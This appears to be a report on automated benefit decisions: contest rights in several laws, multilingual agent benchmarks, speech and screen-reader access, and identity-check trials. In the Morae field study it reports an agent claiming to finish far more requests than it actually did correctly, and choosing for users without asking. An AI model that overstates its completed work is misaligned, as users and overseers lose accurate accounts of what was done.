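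Inside Privacy reports that the ICO's draft guidance, which was open for consultation until 29 May 2026, discusses freezing bank accounts, which may inconvenience some customers but seriously harm others. Under the draft, organisations that can't reliably tell these customers apart should give everyone the safeguards. The draft also doesn't count a system's designers as human involvement in its decisions, because they finish their work before anyone applies.

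The guidance does not cover systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as refusing a type of payment card. The agent that refused Duarte applied an income limit, but it also decided which wage record to use and whether her sister's help counted as income, and no human had settled those questions in advance. An agency might still claim the exclusion, since "income above the limit" sounds like a fixed rule.

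### Colorado, California and federal agencies

Colorado's act covers systems that "materially influence" a decision, so its duties apply even when a human makes the final choice. It requires a notice when people first deal with the system and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a plain-language description of the system's role. People can then request the personal data used, have factual errors corrected and ask for meaningful human review. Developers and users of these systems must keep compliance records for at least three years.

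Enforcement is milder, since only the Attorney General can sue under the act, and until 2030 he must first give a company 60 days to fix the violation if a fix is possible. By 1 January 2027, when the act's duties begin, he must also adopt rules on what the post-refusal notice must contain. An interim draft of the rules came out on 6 October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on that draft by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas. She asks for three things, none of which is yet a settled duty: reasons specific to the decision, protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and records made at the time of what the human reviewer actually considered.

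California's regulations apply to businesses above certain size thresholds and not to government agencies, so Duarte could not use them against a benefits office. From January 2027, a business that uses automation for significant decisions on matters such as credit, housing, jobs or health care must generally let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The rules do not cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result.

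Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, they must test and monitor the system, train its operators, and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum dropped its 2024 predecessor's requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. People who don't know that AI was involved can still use the agency's ordinary appeal, but they have little reason to question the model. The memorandum doesn't cover state agencies like Duarte's.

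### Laws on reaching a person

Some consumer laws let customers reach a person even when they have no decision to dispute. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 gives customers of large companies and essential services the right to speak to a person on request, and companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have given customers who use a chatbot or similar tool the right to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

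A person on the phone may have no power to change anything, so these laws don't give people a right of review. By contrast, since 20 November 2026 the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has let borrowers whose creditworthiness check involved automated processing ask the lender for an explanation, state their view and have the lender review both the assessment and the credit decision.

### How much automation should trigger the duties

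The UK and California rules cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a US advocacy group, told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that this leaves a massive loophole, because a person can press a button while the system makes every choice that matters.

As written, the ICO's draft still counts a decision as solely automated if the person involved only presses the button, because that is not meaningful involvement. But each organisation classifies its own systems, and an applicant cannot see whether an official spent 20 minutes on her file or two seconds. According to the ICO, 84% of organisations that have adopted AI report checking its output and 67% report significant checking, but the regulator's work on recruitment gives reason to doubt these self-reports. EPIC's objection is therefore a fairly strong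 prediction of how organisations will use the rule, though a weak reading of the rule itself.

There is still a reasonable case for the narrow trigger. Most office decisions now involve software, and a law that covered all of them would produce notices that most people would ignore. A human who really made the decision can explain it and answer for it, as EPIC itself points out, and ordinary complaints procedures and discrimination law still apply. The exemption also gives organisations a reason to put a competent person on each case, although it equally encourages them to use incompetent or hurried reviewers, who are cheaper. Experiments on human reviewers cast doubt on whether having a person present is enough.

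The narrow trigger suits a ban better than a duty to give reasons. Forbidding every decision that software has influenced would be unworkable, but explaining a refusal and having someone reconsider it is far less burdensome. An applicant needs both just as much when a clerk has accepted a wrong score as when no clerk was involved. Several newer laws roughly follow this division. Colorado's act, Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive apply even when a human formally made the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, and entitles gig workers who request a review to a reply within two weeks. Companies can't avoid these laws by having a human sign the decision, though they can still argue about what "materially influence" or "supports" means.

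EPIC also notes that contesting a decision takes time and evidence, and that people may go without housing or food while they wait. A rejected job applicant may win a challenge after someone else has started the job. A wider trigger would not fix this problem. SNAP partly addresses it by usually letting a household keep its benefits until the hearing if it appeals a cut by the deadline. None of the six laws in the table has a general rule of that kind.

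### What a right to contest consists of

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) sorts contestation rights along two axes. One runs from detailed rules to open standards, and the other runs from procedure alone to procedure with substantive rights, meaning grounds on which the person ought to win. Article 22 of the GDPR is an open, procedural standard because it grants a right to contest a decision but doesn't specify the steps for doing so or what would make the decision wrong.

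Under US law on credit card billing, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the matter within two billing cycles, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount until then. People can use this right without a lawyer. It works partly because the statute lists what counts as a billing error, and such errors are easy to define, while it is much harder to list in advance every way a hiring decision can be wrong.

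Colorado's 30-day notice brings its law somewhat closer to detailed rules, but all six laws have few substantive rules. The GDPR and Colorado's act let people correct false data, but neither gives the reviewer a rule for when a correction should reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three grounds for reversal that could fill that gap.

Their paper also exposes a weakness in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Telling a customer how different data would have changed her score is mainly advice on recourse. It can help her contest the score if it leads her to a false entry, but it may only tell her that a higher income would have helped, when her objection is that income is a poor guide to whether she pays her phone bill. Thornhill reaches a similar conclusion from the legal side. In Contestability, she argues that a person must be able to identify the grounds for a decision, investigate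 them and put an objection to someone who can change the outcome, and an explanation covers only part of that.

Designers have their own version of the problem. Alfrink, Keller, Kortuem and a colleague reviewed the research literature for *Contestable AI by Design* (2022) and drew from it five features that a contestable system should have. In Duarte's case they would look something like this:

- Built-in safeguards: a second check stops the agent from refusing her on a wage record that is several months old.
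- Interactive control: she or a caseworker can correct an entry before the agent acts on it.
- Explanations: the letter names the wage figure, its source and the period it covers.
- Requests for human review and intervention: she can send the case to an official from the page that shows the refusal.
- Tools for scrutiny: she, or an organisation acting for her, can inspect how the system works and what it has done.

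The framework's six practices are for the people who build and run the system. Before building it, they should add safeguards, such as an assessment of its likely effects. During development, they should test quality and take an "agonistic" approach, which means treating disagreement between developers and the people affected as useful and making room for it in the process. After launch, they should keep monitoring quality, plan for harm and accept oversight by third parties. An agency that learns from appeals that its payroll data is often out of date can fix the data for everyone, including people who never appealed. The framework synthesizes other research and does not test whether systems with these features produce better decisions.

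### One refusal, two notices

Suppose Duarte applies for a job as a cleaning supervisor and an automated screening tool rejects her. She has worked as a cleaner for fourteen months, ten under her maiden name and four under her present surname, but the tool found only those four. The rejection notice could say that "employment information" counted against her, or it could say that the employer's records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve. The contrast between the two versions of the notice comes from Thornhill's comment; the surnames and the other month counts are invented.

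| Objection | "Employment information" | Four recorded months against a twelve-month criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong | She would have to ask for her data and guess which entry mattered | She can document the ten missing months |
| The tool misapplied the criterion | She does not know the criterion | She can ask whether it should have counted part-time or agency work |
| The inference is unsound | She does not know what the employer inferred | She can argue that running a crew abroad shows the same ability |
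| The criterion is unjustified | She does not know there is one | She can ask why twelve months, and whether the rule disadvantages parents returning to work |

With the vague notice, Duarte can still ask for a review, but she can say little more than that she believes the result is wrong. The reviewer will probably look at the same four months and uphold the rejection. She could read the specific notice as advice to work eight more months, but it also lets her see at once that the employer has miscounted, which gives her a ground for challenge.

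Even the specific notice may leave out something Duarte needs. Thornhill separates the factors behind a system's output from the employer's reasons for acting on that output. If the tool gives Duarte 48 points, the employer rejects everyone below 60, and the missing months are worth 8 points, correcting the record would raise her score to 56 and she would still be rejected. She could get the record corrected without ever learning that her score was still below the cut-off, so a usable notice would also give her score, the threshold and the weight of the disputed fact.

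European law comes closest to requiring the specific notice. After Dun & Bradstreet, naming only a category of data can hardly count as explaining the principles actually applied, although a person may have to request that explanation. Article 86 should lead to a similar result for hiring tools on the high-risk list. In California, Duarte could request the logic behind her result, but only if no human was meaningfully involved. Colorado's act requires a description of the tool's role, and an employer might argue that "the tool assessed your employment information" meets that requirement. Whether that argument works will depend on the Attorney General's final rules.

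## Tests of agents in other languages and with alternative input

No accessibility standard obliges Teresa Duarte's agency to offer Portuguese, so her access depends heavily on how well its agent works in languages other than English. Three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) from 2026 test AI agents on the same tasks in several languages. None includes Portuguese or involves real applicants.

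### One government portal in five languages

In *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six working websites: a shop, a forum, a used-car market, a railway, an airline and a government portal where users can file applications, book appointments, pay taxes and look up records. Each site exists in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. All five versions use the same code and database, so a task has the same correct result in every language.

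The agent sees each page as numbered lists of links and forms. It can follow a link, fill in and submit a form, open another page, or stop and give an answer. A program then checks the answer or the state of the database. Each site has 75 text tasks, including some that the agent has to recognise as impossible.

| Model and site | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
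| GPT-6 Luna, all six sites | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, government portal | 76.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all six sites | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, government portal | 77.3% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 77.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all six sites | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, government portal | 76.0% | 80.0% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
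| GPT-OSS-20B, all six sites | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, government portal | 41.3% | 45.3% | 38.7% | 46.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-6 Luna completes 83.6% of the tasks in English, and its score is 14.7 percentage points lower in Amharic. Much of that loss comes from the shop, where its score falls from 90.7% in English to 48.0% in Amharic. The gap on the government portal is only 8 points, but the model fails about a quarter of the portal tasks even in English. Each portal score is based on 75 tasks, so small differences mean little. Gemini, for example, completes only three more portal tasks in Hindi than in English.

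GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can download and run, scores less than half as high in Amharic as in English. An agency that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers might well choose a model like this.

Ordinary clutter on a page can lower an agent's score more than a change of language does. When Monjur and colleagues added a cookie notice and an advert for an app, Gemini's English score fell from 86% to about 11%. GPT-6 Luna's scores fell to about 64% in English and 65% in Amharic, which eliminated the gap between the two languages. The test is harsher than most real websites because a single click on the advert counts as failing the whole task.

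### A skipped filter

One of the LoWAgent examples is a shopping task with a price limit. In English, the agent searches for the product, applies the price filter and picks an item within the limit. In Bengali, it opens the right pages and searches for the right product, but it skips the filter and picks an item that breaks the limit.

Suppose Duarte's agency tells its agent to find her wages for the past 30 days. If the agent skips the date filter and takes the first record under her name, it could retrieve the outdated wage that led to her refusal. A shopper can notice a wrong price in the basket, but Duarte would need to see the period as well as the amount to notice the error, because the outdated figure is also a real wage from her employer.

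### Twenty-three languages, and double the input

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covers far more languages and uses larger models. It draws 699 tasks from four existing benchmarks, which include customer service, food delivery and travel planning. AI models translated the instructions, tools and databases, and every task exists in 23 languages. Seven are high-resource, including English, Spanish and Arabic; eight are medium-resource, including Thai; and eight are low-resource, including Khmer, Lao and Tamil. Low-resource languages have little text available for training AI models. The labels vary between papers, with Hindi classed as low-resource in LoWAgent and medium-resource here.

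Each model tried each task three times. The first three columns show the average success rate per try, and the last two show the share of tasks the model solved all three times.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | High, all three tries | Low, all three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 34.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 34.3% | 29.4% |
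| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 32.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 26.3% | 21.9% |

The models score between 5.7 and 9.5 points lower in the low-resource language group than in the high-resource one. Portuguese would probably belong with Spanish and French, so Duarte's disadvantage should be smaller than a Khmer speaker's. The columns for repeated success are more worrying for a benefits office, which ought to reach the same decision each time it gets the same facts. Even in the high-resource languages, the best models solved only about a third of the tasks on every try.

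Kuang and colleagues had another model label how the agents failed in 1,600 unsuccessful runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. A wrong final result was the most common failure in all four languages. In Thai and Tamil, a larger share of failures came from misusing tools or getting stuck in loops. In Tamil, for instance, agents sometimes gave a tool search terms in the wrong language. Errors that were plainly about language made up only 3% to 5% of each model's failures. An applicant may therefore get fluent replies from an agent that is handling the case badly.

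Low-resource languages also cost more to serve. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. On the same service tasks, low-resource runs used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens as English runs, although the number of turns hardly changed. Most of the extra cost seems to come from the text itself, since the same fixed instructions took 1.89 to 2.51 times as many tokens. On shopping tasks, the agents also needed up to 1.8 times as many tool calls, perhaps because they had to keep rewording their searches. An agency that caps spending per case would therefore cut off Lao speakers sooner than English speakers.

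Agents also switch out of the user's language. In a sample of 2,000 runs where this happened, 91.2% of the switches were to English. Many were short remarks made before the agent used a tool. Sighted readers can ignore these remarks, but they are more of a nuisance to someone whose screen reader is set to Tamil, for example, and pronounces the English words as Tamil.

### When the tools and rules change language too

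An agent has to read the conversation, descriptions of its tools, the rules it must follow and the records it looks up. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, translated each of these separately to find out which ones cause problems. They used 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino.

With everything in English, agents succeeded 62% of the time. The rate was 61% when only the conversation was in another language, 55% when only the tool descriptions were, and 51% when the rules and records were translated as well. The 55% comes from two models and the other figures from three, so it is only roughly comparable with them. With everything translated, success rates ranged from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin.

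This is fairly good news for Duarte. Her agency's rules and records are in English, so she would be adding a Portuguese conversation to an English system, and these figures suggest that would reduce the agent's performance only slightly. An office in Thailand that runs entirely in Thai has a harder problem.

Most of the errors were procedural. In the fully translated setting, agents left out a required action about six times per 100 turns and broke a rule about as often, but gave a tool a wrong value less than once. Agents seem likely to make the same kinds of errors with benefit rules, which have exceptions and required steps. Nguyen and colleagues also counted critical errors, which depart from what the user wants or which nobody can repair. The rate of critical errors was 38% in English and 52% in fully translated Thai.

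### Translated tasks, simulated users and small models

Some of the measured gap may come from the tests themselves. In SEATauBench, another language model plays the customer, and its critical error rate was 21% in English and up to 31% in the other languages. Real applicants also mix languages, misspell words and leave out facts they don't realize are important.

Translation adds some error too. Native speakers checked about 1,000 passages of SEATauBench and found four serious mistakes. Reviewers approved 2,894 corrections, but the published scores come from the version before those corrections. For the sixteen medium- and low-resource languages in BabelArena, a model rather than a person rated the sample translations. LoWAgent has better checks, since native speakers reviewed its translations and people carried out every task to confirm that it was solvable.

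None of the three benchmarks tested the strongest models available in late 2026. LoWAgent tested small models from OpenAI and Google with reasoning switched off, and even smaller open models. BabelArena tested larger models, but they are no longer the newest. Monjur and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1 to help translate and write the tasks, but did not test it on them.

The strongest models would probably score higher in every language, but it is less clear whether they would narrow the gap between languages. GPT-6 Luna is newer than GPT-5.6 Luna, yet it loses more points in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Qwen 3.8 Max beats its predecessor in all three BabelArena groups, but its gap between high- and low-resource languages is slightly wider. Extra training may do more to narrow the gap. When Monjur and colleagues trained two small open models on some of the LoWAgent tasks, success rose by around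 5%, with larger gains in the other four languages than in English.

### Speech, stammering and communication devices

Someone who can't type easily may prefer to talk to an agent, which then depends on speech recognition. The usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the system gets wrong, $D$ the number it misses, $I$ the number it adds, and $N$ the number the person said. Good systems have an error rate below 5% on typical speech.

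Dysarthria is a speech impairment caused by neurological damage that affects control of the speech muscles. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) compares eight commercial services on recordings of dysarthric speakers. The best had error rates of about 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% for severe dysarthria. Four of the eight use language models that might in principle guess a garbled word from its context, but these four did no better on severe cases.

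The error rate counts every word equally, so an agent with a low rate can still make a serious mistake. If Duarte says she earns nine hundred a month, mishearing "nine" counts the same as mishearing "a". The agent should therefore repeat amounts and dates back to the caller, even when its average error rate is low.

Training a speech recogniser on one person's voice can help a great deal. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) describes a version of the recogniser Whisper adapted to a single speaker whom other people also find hard to understand. Its error rates were 9.7% and 7.8%. This method needs recordings of the speaker, which a benefits office won't have for a first-time caller, so it suits a person's own phone or agent better than an agency's helpline.

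*Cripping AI* (2026) reports that voice commands and automatic captions, designed for fluency and speed, often work very poorly for people who stammer. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) distinguishes blocks, prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words and interjections, each of which causes different problems for a speech recogniser. A block may sound like silence, and a voice agent that treats silence as the end of a sentence will start talking over the caller.

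*τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of simulated phone calls, records interruptions, delays and missing replies, which word error rates don't measure. In one three-minute call to a shop, with street noise in the background, the agent interrupted the caller five times and twice failed to answer. People who stammer could say which of these failures make them hang up, but relatively few studies involve them or speech therapists in defining the problem or interpreting the errors, according to the review in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026).

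Some people who can't rely on speech use a communication device, which they may operate with their eyes or a single switch. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, compare spoken conversation, at more than 150 words a minute, with devices that can be as slow as 2 words a minute. The web accessibility criterion on time limits would let an agency offer ten minutes in place of one, which is enough for 20 words at that speed. Language models could speed up writing by suggesting whole sentences. But Frisch and colleagues point out that a tired user may increasingly accept them, and a sentence that is nearly right may be good enough for a chat but not for a statement of income. They propose judging a device partly by whether the person achieved what they set out to do, which would also be a sensible test for a benefits agent.

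The figures for dysarthria can't be used for strong accents, which alter speech in other ways. The three agent benchmarks don't include a sign language, so their scores don't apply to deaf people who prefer to sign.

### Blind users with and without an agent

An agent can also be the alternative input, as when a blind person states a goal and the agent operates the screen. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave such an agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week and collected 638 requests. Of the 576 feasible requests, the agent reported finishing 484 but had completed only 189 of those correctly.

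In 113 cases the agent made a mistake. In the remaining 182, the user had left something open, such as a travel date, or several options fitted the request, and the agent chose without asking. Interviews suggested that in 95% of such situations the participants had not realised there was a choice. Propel's test of SNAP applications found the same kind of guessing, but a sighted applicant has a chance of spotting the guess on the screen.

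The same four people then compared the agent with a screen reader alone. They completed 40% of tasks with the agent and 25% without it, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217. The difference in speed is more convincing than the difference in success rates, which amounts to only a few tasks because each person had six.

Peng and colleagues later built Morae, an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. At every step, it checks whether the request is incomplete or several options fit. If so, it gathers any missing detail the user needs for an informed choice, then stops and presents the options in a small form that works with a screen reader. Otherwise, it carries on.

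The test of Morae's pausing used 256 tasks, half of which called for a pause. On that half, Morae succeeded on 65.6% of tasks and OpenAI's Operator on 50.8%. On the tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded on 44.8% and Operator on 55.5%. About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early.

Ten other blind or low-vision people used three agents for nine tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor, such as adding the highest-rated beer to a basket or changing the details of an event. On average, they completed 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Morae extends. All ten preferred Morae, although it was the slowest, at 129 seconds against 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI, largely because it often asked questions. The developers were testing their own design, on the older model GPT-4o, with people who already knew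 AI tools well.

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, followed eight blind people for three weeks as they used an agent in their everyday work on Windows computers. The participants gave 1,258 commands, and GPT-5 fully carried out 52.5% of them. It partly carried out about another third, completing an average of 68% of the necessary steps before failing. When the researchers ran the same commands through four other models, Claude Sonnet did best, fully carrying out 48.5%.

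Some of the failures resemble what happened in the Bengali shopping task. An agent told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14 might change the font but not the size. Missed conditions like this accounted for about a fifth of GPT-5's partial completions. These commands were in English, so a change of language can't fully explain such failures. In another case, the agent chose to save a file as a PDF but never pressed the final Save button. An agent that did this with a SNAP form would leave the applicant believing she had applied, and her claim would count only from the later date when the form was actually submitted.

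Some participants avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents, so the 52.5% leaves out much of what a benefits application involves. One of them said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

Practised screen-reader users can outperform an agent. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, gave 60 everyday computer tasks to eight blind or low-vision people, eight sighted people and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sighted group completed 99% of the tasks, taking 92 seconds per task on average. The blind and low-vision group completed 85%, averaging 211 seconds, and the agent completed 78%.

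This seems to contradict the Morae interviews, where the agent did better than the screen reader, but the choice of tasks may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues picked tasks that participants had already tried to hand over to an agent, and half of them involved an ambiguous choice. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues adapted theirs from help pages and forums and gave each a clear end state. Someone filling in a benefits form with a few awkward pages might do best to keep control and call on the agent when stuck.

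Sharing the work like this is still difficult. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues restricted the agent to the keyboard, as most screen-reader users are, its success rate fell from 78% to 42%. With the screen magnified to 150%, it fell to 28%. A blind user can't easily follow or take over from an agent that relies on a mouse and a full view of the screen.

### The labels that agents and screen readers share

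Websites and apps carry a hidden description of what is on the screen, which developers originally provided for screen readers. For each control, it can give a role (such as button or text box), a name and a current value. On a benefits form, one entry might be a text box named "Monthly income before tax" with no value yet. A screen reader speaks this entry aloud, and an agent can read it as text. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) argues that this is cheaper and less ambiguous than working out from a screenshot what each box is for.

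The agent in the Morae field study worked largely this way. It took the page's code, discarded invisible and empty elements, and kept and numbered the controls that had a role or a label. The language model then chose a numbered control and an action, such as typing 900 into box 14. A label helps both a blind user and the agent know what belongs in a text box. If the developer forgot it, the user hears only that there is an empty text box, and the agent has to guess. One blind participant in the study said that an interface made accessible to screen-reader users is probably easier for an AI to navigate.

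Good labels alone are not enough. Kodandaram and colleagues gave every model both the hidden description and a screenshot, but GPT-5 still invented controls or clicked in the wrong place in about a quarter of its unsuccessful runs. Thota's system is a prototype, and he has proposed but not run a comparison with screenshot-based agents.

The labels are also often missing or wrong. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) cites studies that found at least one such error in more than 90% of iPhone screens, Android screens and web pages. Bigham's device, which costs less than $30, captures the screen image and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements, so the agent needs no labels and nobody has to install software on the computer it controls.

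If agents learn to manage without labels, website owners lose one reason to fix them, and people who use a screen reader without an agent would be no better off. One of Bigham's prototypes partly addresses this by recognising the controls in a picture of the screen and rebuilding the screen as a web page with readable labels, which a blind person can use with their own screen reader. He built it as a demonstration and did not measure its accuracy.

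## Trials and field studies of strict and light identity checks

Teresa Duarte has to prove her identity before the agency's agent can act on anything she has told it. The best evidence on how such checks affect honest people comes from fingerprint readers in Indian ration shops and from American products that compare a selfie with an identity card. These products are not AI agents, but an agent would probably use a similar one for this step, so the failure rates should apply fairly well.

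### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India's public distribution system sells heavily subsidised grain through licensed dealers, but some of the grain disappears before it reaches the households entitled to it, a loss economists call leakage. The state of Jharkhand tried to reduce leakage by putting fingerprint readers in the shops. To collect its ration, a household normally needed a member whose fingerprint matched the record in Aadhaar, India's national identity database.

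*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) compares randomly chosen sub-districts where the state installed the readers first with others that were still waiting for them. The readers alone did not reduce leakage, and they slightly increased the time and trips the average household needed to collect its grain. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received about 10% less.

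A fingerprint reader stops strangers from drawing someone else's ration and dealers from claiming rations for invented customers. It doesn't stop a dealer from giving a genuine customer four kilos and recording five. If most theft happens this way, the check burdens every customer but catches few thieves.

In a later phase, the state used sales data from the readers to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and cut the next delivery by that amount. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of grain households received. Some dealers no longer had the stock shown in the records, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers. This phase was not randomized, so the estimates rest on comparisons over time and are less reliable than those from the trial.

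Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. They blame much of the damage on how the state managed the transition, so a slower one might have kept most of the savings with less harm to beneficiaries.

The words "at some point" matter because these households had to pass the check every time they collected food. If an honest household has a 2% chance of failing in any month, and the failures are independent, about 21% of households will fail at least once in a year. Duarte has to prove her identity only once, when she applies. If an agency made her repeat the selfie with every monthly report, its system would be closer to the one in Jharkhand.

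### Testing the parts

A remote identity check usually has three parts. One product inspects a photograph of the identity document, another compares a selfie with the picture on the document, and a third, the liveness check, tries to confirm that the camera saw a live person and not a printed photograph or a mask. The US Department of Homeland Security tested the three parts separately. Only 5% of the more than 3,000 possible combinations of products let legitimate users through at least 90% of the time, according to an official interviewed in Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025).

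The failures multiply. If the steps fail independently, the share of honest people who get through is

$$p = p_{\text{document}} \times p_{\text{match}} \times p_{\text{liveness}}$$

so three steps that each pass 96% of honest people together pass only about 88%. To reach 90%, each step has to pass about 96.6%.

An agency that chooses its supplier carefully can expect better results than the 5% figure suggests. Some components were very bad, and each of these spoiled every combination that contained it. Nobody sells most of these combinations, and the figure doesn't measure how many people use the good ones.

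The department has since run a second round, with different systems and its own pass marks.

| Part | First round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Document inspection | 12 systems; the department withheld the detailed results | 6 of 7 systems missed a pass mark for accepting real documents, rejecting fakes or both |
| Selfie match | 9 of 16 systems wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of people | 10 of 16 met every pass mark; 5 met the stricter goals |
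| Liveness | The median system passed 85% of people if it asked them to do something, and all of them if it did not | Better than document inspection, much worse than matching |

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives the first-round figures. Liveness checks that ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Older applicants would have done better with checks that only analyse an ordinary selfie. Some systems of each kind stopped every attack, so the extra demands on the user did not obviously improve security.

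Face matching is now the strongest of the three parts, but performance varies between systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three of the 16 matching systems in the 2025 round rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. On the median system, impostors of similar age, sex and background to their victim succeeded 11 times as often as random ones. A system's error rate against random strangers can therefore understate the risk from impostors who resemble their victims.

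Document inspection is the weakest part of these identity checks. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes one system that rejected more than 97% of real identity cards yet accepted over 10% of fakes. Another rejected only 0.6% of real cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. The cards came from only two states, Maryland and California. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* also reports wide variation between vendors in liveness detection.

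### A dim room and no staff

In most of these tests, someone made sure the lighting was good. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when no one does, in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. They had 634 paid volunteers take selfies on three smartphone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial liveness products. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of real people.

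| Condition | Products that rejected under 3% of real people on every phone | Predicted rejections for a typical product |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Good lighting, an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Very dim lighting, staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Some results were far from the average. One product rejected nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of volunteers when they used an iPhone and 4% when they used a Samsung. An agency that tried this product in its own office, on its own phones, could easily have bought it without seeing the problem.

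The middle row is closest to what Duarte would face, since nobody will be with her to tell her to hold the phone higher. Her phone is also older than any in the test. Howard and colleagues varied the light and the method of capture separately and did not test automatic capture in a dim room, which is presumably how many people who work during the day apply.

### Whole products on people's own phones

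The US General Services Administration, which runs shared services for federal agencies, paid for a more realistic test. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,991 people who photographed their identity cards and themselves with their own devices, wherever they were. Each person went through five commercial products in random order. A rejection at any step, from a blurred card to a failed face match, counted as one error.

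The researchers tested whether any group failed more often than the rest. For each product, they resampled their data 1,000 times to find how far a group's rejection rate could differ from the average by chance. They called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside that margin. The product names below are code names.

| Product | Honest people rejected | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
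|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black people and people with darker skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

The definition is lenient. Hedgehog met it despite turning away more than half of all participants, because no group stood out. Badger's margin is so wide that a group could fail 22% of the time without the test detecting it. Only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin tones, which widens the margins, and their rejection rates came close to the upper limit for three products besides Dingo. The study is good evidence that one product treated Black applicants worse, but rather weak evidence that the others did not.

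The best product in the study wrongly rejected about one in ten honest people, far more than the better components did in the laboratory. This must be partly because the study added up the errors from every step and let people use their own cameras at home. Participants also never learned whether they had passed, so they could not fix a problem such as glare on the card and try again, as a real applicant might. However, Fatima and colleagues left out everyone who gave up before finishing all five products, and those people probably found the technology harder to use than the others did.

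The published results do not cover how well the five products stop impostors, so a benefits agency choosing between Marmot and Badger would have only half of the information it needs.

### Where US states put the check

What a rejection costs an applicant depends a great deal on when it happens. The Digital Benefits Network's *2024 Edition* (2024), a survey of online applications for six US benefit programmes, recorded where each state asks for proof of identity. Biometric Update's *Challenges remain in effective digital ID management for public benefits, report says* summarises the counts:

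- 21 applications put the check before the form, so a person who fails can't start.
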